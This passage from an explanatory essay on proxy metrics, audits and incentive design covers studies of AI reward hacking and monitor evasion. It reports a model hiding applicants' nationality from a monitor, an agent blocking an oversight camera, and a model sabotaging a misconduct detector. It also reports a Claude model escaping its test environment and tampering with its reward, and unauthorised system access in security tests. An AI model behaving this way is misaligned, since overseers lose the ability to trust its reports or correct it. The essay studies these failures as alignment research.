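In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality.

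The ordinarily trained model covertly conveyed the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, then rejected the English teacher's application. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its accuracy.

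The monitor probably did little to cause this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment shows that training on outcomes can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but it is weak evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide it.

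The third setting was a small grid in which a simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent that looked one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in only one box, as the designers wanted. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but they could still find a range of steps over which it did so without blocking the camera.

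The method works only if the overseer bases approval on foresight. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers instead based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The hidden signals came back because the summary could influence the copy's decision.

That requirement is also the method's main drawback. MONA requires principals to judge each action, but they score outcomes largely because they can't do that. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves, now known as Move 37, looked like a blunder to leading players at first. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers accept this because the same restriction keeps a system from learning harmful strategies that nobody understands.

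How much a developer loses by restricting a program to strategies people can understand therefore depends on how much better the incomprehensible ones are. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly and the worst a strange move can do is lose a game, so the restriction would be wasteful. When the score is distorted, a strange move that raises it might be brilliant or gaming, and the overseer can't tell which.

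MONA also can't prevent gaming that takes a single step. The programming model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users could do so in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no bigger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but a capable agent might then need a great many approvals.

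In January 2025, the MONA paper said the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. The Hugging Face attack eighteen months later involved long chains of preparation, which MONA is meant to discourage. MONA might not have prevented them, because it only removes a reason to learn such behaviour in training. Agents could still learn it elsewhere or work out a plan during the task.

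### Hiding which work will count

If a delegate games a score because he knows exactly how it works, the principal could try making the scoring less predictable. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this in 1830 for civil service examinations, reasoning that candidates who can't predict the questions have to study everything. Ederer and colleagues examine when unpredictable scoring works as a basis for pay.

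In their model, a delegate does two tasks, and the principal wants a reasonable amount of both. The delegate finds one task easier, but the principal doesn't know which. She can measure the results of both and pays a fixed rate for each. If she announces the rates, she can't get both types of delegate to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. So she prepares two pay schemes, one mainly rewarding the first task and the other mainly rewarding the second, and commits to choosing between them at random after he has done the work.

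Suppose the contractor has 10 hours to divide between tiling and sealing, and he enjoys tiling more, by the equivalent of £2 an hour. If the homeowner pays £15 an hour for either, he tiles for all 10 hours. If she says she will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task to pay for, at £30 an hour, his average pay is still £150 however he divides his time. But if he only tiles, he gets either £300 or nothing, while if he spends 5 hours on each, he is sure of £150.

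Let h be his hours of tiling and r his dislike of risk, as in the earlier formulas. The variance of his pay is 900(h − 5)², so he chooses h to maximise

2h − ½r × 900(h − 5)².

If r is 0.002, he tiles for about 6.1 hours and seals for 3.9. If r is 0.0002, the uncertainty hardly bothers him and he tiles for all 10 hours. Larger stakes would move him closer to an even split.

The coin toss also makes his pay depend more on luck. When he is paid £15 for each task, good luck on one can offset bad luck on the other. Paying £30 for only one of them doubles the variance in his pay from independent measurement errors, so he will want a higher fee.

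Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is worse than openness in any of three situations:

- The principal already knows which task the delegate prefers, so she can adjust the rates openly.
- The delegate doesn't mind risk enough to divide his effort.
- She doesn't value balance enough to pay for it.

Keeping the scoring secret is better if, for example, the delegate has only a slight preference between the tasks, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the person delegating can measure results accurately. In these cases, secrecy can give her almost as much as she would get if she knew his preference.

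Both tasks must also be measurable. The homeowner can hide whether she'll pay for tiling or sealing, but if she can't score honest advice, the contractor knows it will never affect the pay.

The argument mostly fails for a trained AI system. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which makes the system behave like a delegate who doesn't mind risk. Tossing a coin to choose between two scores then has the same effect as announcing their average. The developer could reward the square root of the result on a randomly chosen task, which would make the average reward highest when the system divides its effort evenly. But rewarding the sum of the two square roots would have the same effect without any secrecy.

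Hiding a test can still help, as it did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, because a coding agent can't write a special answer for a test it can't see. But keeping the scorer secret can also make things worse. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor is also a delegate, and may serve whoever pays for the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited how many factories an auditor could take on and for how many years in a row. Inaccurate auditors could lose their certification. Even so, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests that some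 auditors weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
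2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeated readings showed them to be.

The researchers also had some readings repeated at the other factories. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading would attract little attention. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Ordinary auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeated ones. Auditors under the new arrangement reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than ordinary auditors did, which closed at least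 half of that gap.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. This result matters more than the improvement in reporting, because the purpose of honest audits was cleaner air.

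Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared each auditor's work under the two. So the scheme didn't work merely by bringing in more honest people. It is harder to say which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

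Checking one reading in five can be enough if the penalty is large. Suppose an auditor gains 2,000 rupees by inventing a reading. If a repeat visit always exposes him, he has a reason to be honest once the loss from exposure exceeds 10,000 rupees. The old rules threatened a larger loss, but almost nobody checked the readings.

The experiment applies fairly directly to audits of AI companies, where the developer often chooses the evaluator and controls its access. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it decided which week of the Hugging Face incident outsiders would examine. Neither fact shows that the evaluators were dishonest, but a developer that can choose its next evaluator has some influence over the current one, as the factories did.

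The comparison is weaker for checking the auditors. A second agency can measure emissions from the same chimney and get roughly the same number, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether an agent was trying to deceive anyone. Repeated audits work best for facts that a second auditor can check, such as whether an agent had internet access or altered a log.

### When approval becomes the score

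One objection to all these arrangements is that a judge's approval is itself a score. If the contractor's bonus depends on the landlord's opinion, he might polish the taps to impress her. AI judges that apply a list of criteria have the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their system has an incentive to manipulate its overseer.

The objection is correct, but judgement still differs from a formula. A landlord who notices that the waterproofing is missing can hold it against the contractor even if she had never thought he might skip it, whereas a bonus for days saved would have rewarded him for skipping it. Judgement is better than a formula when the judge can recognise bad conduct that she couldn't have listed in advance, but not when the delegate can hide the conduct or make it look good.

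A more knowledgeable overseer helps only if she judges the right thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases her approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the loan model will score. Experienced traders might notice the hidden references to nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing she was rewarding the trick.

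The amount of optimisation pressure also matters. A contractor who meets his landlord once a year has few chances to learn her blind spots, but an AI system in training may receive millions of judgements from the same program, and any consistent error in them will shape what it learns. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. The more often developers train on a judge's opinion, the less they should rely on that opinion to check whether the training worked.

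Developers can keep a separate auditor and leave its findings out of the training score. They can still use the findings to decide whether to release the system. Keeping the findings out of training protects the audit only if the developers don't keep adjusting the system until it passes. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dangerous system one time in ten. If the developers submit ten dangerous versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. The auditor therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

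## Choosing and shaping delegates who value what is not measured

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage protects unscored work only because the contractor will do some work without a bonus. The model takes that willingness as given, but a homeowner can look for a contractor who has more of it, and an AI developer can try to train it into a system. A delegate who cares about the true objective needs less scoring, and a flawed score changes his behaviour less.

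### Matching workers to missions

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak analyse this kind of hiring in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). Some employers have a mission, such as running a religious school or treating poor patients, and some workers care about a particular mission as well as money.

A simplified version of their model gives an idea of what such a worker is worth. He chooses the probability e that a project succeeds, at a cost to himself of £5,000 × e². Success is worth π to the employer and θ to him. She pays a bonus b if the project succeeds, but she can't fine him if it fails. He sets e = (b + θ)/£10,000, and her expected profit, e(π − b), is largest when

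b = ½(π − θ).

Suppose π is £8,000. If the worker cares only about money, the best bonus is £4,000, the project succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the employer expects to make £1,600. If he values success at £4,000, the best bonus is only £2,000, but the project succeeds 60 per cent of the time and she expects to make £3,600. When the measure of success is distorted, the smaller bonus also gives him less reason to game the measure.

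A teacher who would work hard for a religious school may have no such motivation at a secular one. Besley and Ghatak find that when employers compete for staff, workers end up with employers whose missions they share, and those employers have less need for strong incentives. But people who joined for a mission may resist even sensible changes to it.

### When a biased delegate is better

In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer wants workers who share her aims. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, show that an employer may do better with a worker who cares more than she does about what she measures badly.

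In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two uses, such as profit and environmental performance. He knows more than the board about how productive each use is at the moment. Without bonuses, he would give profit his own preferred share, α. The board's preferred share is a*. With a bonus of b₁ on measured profit and b₂ on measured environmental performance, he chooses

a = α + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c,

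where ε₁ and ε₂ are how much each use currently raises its measure, and c is how much he dislikes departing from α.

The board needs bonuses to make the manager act on what he knows. Profit figures track real profit fairly well, so a strong bonus on them is worthwhile, but environmental measures are so poor that a strong bonus on them would mostly encourage gaming. The board therefore sets the profit bonus, b₁, above the environmental bonus, b₂, and the manager gives profit more weight than the board would like. Lowering b₁ would reduce this imbalance but give him less reason to use what he knows. The board can also hire a manager who already favours the environment.

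If all the uncertain quantities vary equally, with a standard deviation equal to their average of 1, the best manager has

α = a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between each measure and the true result, and k is how costly departures from a* are to the board. The table uses ρ₁ = 0.9, ρ₂ = 0.5, c = k = 1 and a* = 50 per cent.

| Manager's preferred share for profit | Bonus on profit | Bonus on environment | Average share he gives profit | Joint surplus |
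|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as the board) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 57% | 1.252 |
| 40% (the best choice) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% | 1.255 |

The second manager's bias exactly offsets the pull of the bonuses, so on average he divides the budget as the board wants, even though the bonuses favour profit more than before. In this example, the bonuses raise the surplus from 1 to about 1.25, and choosing the biased manager adds only 0.003. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that bias is worth more when the manager's private knowledge matters more, when the two measures differ more in quality, and when departures from a* do more harm.

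They also prove that the board should hire a manager who shares its preferences in any of four cases:

- He knows nothing useful that the board doesn't.
- Both measures are worthless.
- Both measures are perfect.
- One measure reveals exactly how he divided the budget.

The model is meant for work that a principal can't divide between people, and it assumes she can tell which way each candidate is biased. Chaigneau and Sahuguet concede in a footnote that this may be hard. They suggest a hospital should hire doctors who like to take time over each patient, and pay them for short-term results. But that pay may most attract doctors who already prefer the surgery and prescriptions that produce such results. A hospital that can't tell the two kinds of doctor apart could end up with a staff biased toward those treatments.

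Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why companies that profess environmental and social goals pay their chief executives almost entirely for financial results. Walker, a critic they cite, calls the small environmental bonuses at such companies "window dressing". Researchers can't tell from pay figures alone which explanation is right. They would also need to know whether these companies hire chief executives who care more about the environment.

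### Recruiting health workers in Zambia

Principals who hire for motivation often worry that good pay and prospects will attract the wrong people. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee tested this when the Zambian government was recruiting community health workers for a new position (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). The recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in some districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the others. The job and the pay were the same everywhere.

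The career posters did attract applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less able. The more able applicants were as committed as those who answered the community posters, and the selection panels tended to hire these more able applicants. Health workers recruited with career posters made 29 per cent more household visits than those recruited with community posters, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25 per cent lower.

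Because everyone had the same job, the difference came from who was hired, not from how they were paid. The result doesn't contradict Besley and Ghatak, since the people hired under both kinds of poster cared about patients. But it shows that an employer who makes a job unattractive to ambitious people in the hope of getting devoted ones can end up with less able staff who are no more devoted. The result also depended on panels that could pick out good candidates.

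### When pay changes what people want

Choosing a motivated delegate is less useful if the score weakens that motivation. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on how rewards affect motivation. In a typical experiment, people worked on an interesting puzzle, some for a promised reward, and the experimenter then left them alone to do as they liked. Those promised a reward were less likely to carry on with the puzzle. Praise tended to have the opposite effect.

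In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli school pupils collect for charity door to door. Unpaid groups collected an average of 239 shekels. The researchers offered other groups a percentage of what they collected, paid from separate funds. Groups offered 1 per cent collected an average of 154 shekels, and groups offered 10 per cent collected 219. The small payment seems to have made pupils see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

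This evidence has limits. Most of the psychological experiments lasted about an hour and measured what people did in their free time, but employers care about what people do while being paid. In another of Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments, students answered more test questions correctly for a good payment than for none. The teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh were small, yet pupils improved even in subjects that earned no bonus. Displacement therefore does not always happen, and the risk is probably greatest when the payment is small and people would gladly have done the work for nothing.

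In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how institutions can change what people value. A person with rich and subtle values joins an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and gradually adopts that version in place of their own. For instance, a student who came to university to understand the world ends up caring about her average mark. Unlike a contractor who games a bonus, she would keep pursuing the number even if nobody rewarded her for it.

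Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the person's values. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion is enough to explain it, because every proxy leaves something out, and a simple one can help people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to apply. He therefore uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a delegate with limited resources to ask when pursuing a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

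Neth thinks the compactness condition is the wrong test. It rules out any true objective with a limit on how bad outcomes can be, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. It also doesn't guarantee a loss, because the omitted attributes may be tolerable even at their minimum. He instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which holds if an attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every attainable outcome with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Anyone who then pursues the proxy far enough will end up worse off than when they started.

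Suppose the student's marks are x and her understanding is y, both at least zero. She values x + y, and her limited time means that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If she pursues marks alone, she ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Her total falls by about 1.75 if she started at (3, 3), but rises by about 0.25 if she started at (2, 2), where she was using much less of her time. Whether a metric does harm can therefore depend on how fully the student was using her time before.

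Neth's analysis partly supports Nguyen, but it covers only where pursuing a metric eventually leads, not how soon. One remedy he considers is to pursue a proxy while watching whether life is getting better, and to stop when it isn't. Value capture threatens this remedy in particular, because a student who has come to want marks for their own sake may no longer have a separate standard by which to notice that her education is getting worse. So Nguyen seems right that adopting the metric as one's own value does harm beyond that of being scored on it.

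### What an AI system learns by gaming

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, examines what else an AI model learns when it learns to game its tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts by producing a weaker tool for detecting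 misconduct.

After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, which researchers call *inoculation prompting*, worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misconduct worse, probably because a model learns to act like a rule-breaker only when it cheats against orders. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting as a backstop when it trains Claude.

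Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained it on coding problems based on ImpossibleBench, which it could pass only by cheating. In some training runs, they added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the instructions. They then tested the model for unrelated misconduct, for example by giving it a chance to frame a colleague or to use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

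Models that learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested. Giving permission seems to work in some settings, but nobody has established which ones.

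Permission also does not stop the gaming itself. Training on examples can work better. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that was trained on demonstrations of cheating, each paired with a request to cheat, and did not develop a habit of cheating. In reinforcement learning, where the model finds its own way to a high score, permission may even speed up the cheating.

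Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the permission as a belief before the scored training began. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. In interviews, the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A developer who had relied on the interviews would have predicted that the documents would make the model less misaligned.

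### Training on the worst tasks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a follow-up study from August 2026. The company trained a large Claude model on 80 of its real training tasks that earlier models had gamed or that reviewers had found open to gaming. The resulting model was strongly driven to get high scores. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice when that would satisfy a grader.

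The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It doesn't show how much harm a few faulty tasks would do among thousands of sound ones, which is the more usual situation. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems including gaming, broken tasks and wrong settings. It thinks such tasks contribute disproportionately to misconduct but are not the only cause.

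The misconduct spread less widely than in the 2025 study. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the follow-up, notes that the model was no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to tests or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that a grader would score the result. The two studies used different models and training, so it isn't clear why one found general misconduct and the other misconduct tied to grading. Customers may find the second pattern harder to notice, because the system behaves well in conversation but badly when asked to pass a test.

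### Treating the score as evidence

A developer could also build a system that doesn't take its score literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her scoring rule gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot should instead treat the rule as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

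Their main assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a rule if it produces behaviour she would truly approve of in the setting she designed it for. If her true objective is w*, the probability that she writes the rule w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that setting),

where β measures how good she is at writing rules. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the rule she wrote to the objectives she might have had.

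Alice's setting contained no lava. A penalty of 10 for lava, a value of zero and a reward of 10 would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell from her rule which she would want. It should therefore be very unsure about lava, but fairly sure about grass, which she saw.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. If the three values are equally likely, they average zero, and a robot that maximises the average will still take a short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst-case result across the objectives it considers possible, which leads it around the lava.

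They tested this on simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings that didn't identify lava. The method also reduced a simple kind of gaming. In that test, two sensors agreed about every square during design but disagreed about some later, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

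A contractor could interpret his bonus in the same way. The homeowner wrote it with ordinary jobs in mind, where nobody leaves out the waterproofing, so the bonus is no reason to think she would accept a kitchen without any. He would either do the waterproofing or ask her before skipping it.

The method requires the system to know what setting the designer had in mind and to include her true objective among the ones it considers. The original version handles only objectives that are weighted sums of features, and it treats the designer's mistakes as random, whereas real designers tend to repeat the same ones. Caution can also mean missing benefits, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will drive around a pot of gold as well as a pool of lava.

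Later work tries to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), she writes a separate rule for each of several settings, and the system infers one objective that would explain them all. This is easier for her than writing one rule that works everywhere, but it assumes that her mistakes in one setting are independent of her mistakes in the others. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system asks her to choose between possible rules, and it selects the questions whose answers would be most informative.

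Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem is about an agent that pursues its objective as written. An agent that treated the objective as evidence could be more careful, but it would still have only the information in the score and whatever it already knew about people. Treating the objective as evidence also requires a system that plans with the objective it has inferred. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, regardless of how the system might have interpreted the score, so the idea is hard to apply to how developers now train language models.

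### Are values harder to verify than outcomes?

The obvious objection to this is that a homeowner can't measure a contractor's conscientiousness the way she can count the days a job takes. If she could verify that he cared about her kitchen, she would hardly need the rest of the theory.

Recent experience with AI systems supports the objection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In separate research on repairing alignment failures, it describes its automated tests of conduct as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Scoring a value directly can also fail in the way other metrics do. During training, one Claude model increased a reward meant to encourage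 honesty by piling on disclaimers.

People can also fake values. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that medical students could show their commitment by giving time or money to charity. But once hospitals look for this, ambitious students will volunteer whether or not they care about patients, and volunteering will become another measure that students game.

Selecting delegates for their values can help even if the principal can't verify those values precisely. Suppose 20 per cent of contractors are careful, and 80 per cent of careful contractors and 30 per cent of careless ones get a good reference from a former client. If a homeowner considers only contractors with a good reference, 40 per cent of them will be careful. If she requires two good references and their errors are independent, the figure rises to 64 per cent. More than a third of her candidates would still skip waterproofing if she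 paid them to hurry, so she should also keep any bonus for speed small. References stop helping if careless contractors learn to get good ones as often as careful contractors do.

Evidence of a person's values is more reliable when faking it would require a sacrifice. Chaigneau and Sahuguet cite research that found company scientists accepting lower pay for the chance to do basic research, which someone who cared only about money would not do. It also helps to know how a person behaved when he had no reason to expect a reward, so the homeowner might ask a former client whether the contractor pointed out a fault he could have hidden.

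Developers can look for similar evidence by creating situations where the score and the true objective conflict. Since the July incidents, Anthropic has added a test with a security task that has no permitted solution, to see whether the model stops or looks for a forbidden one. Such a test is more informative than an interview, as the models with implanted beliefs showed, but it stays informative only while developers keep it out of training and the model can't tell it from real work.
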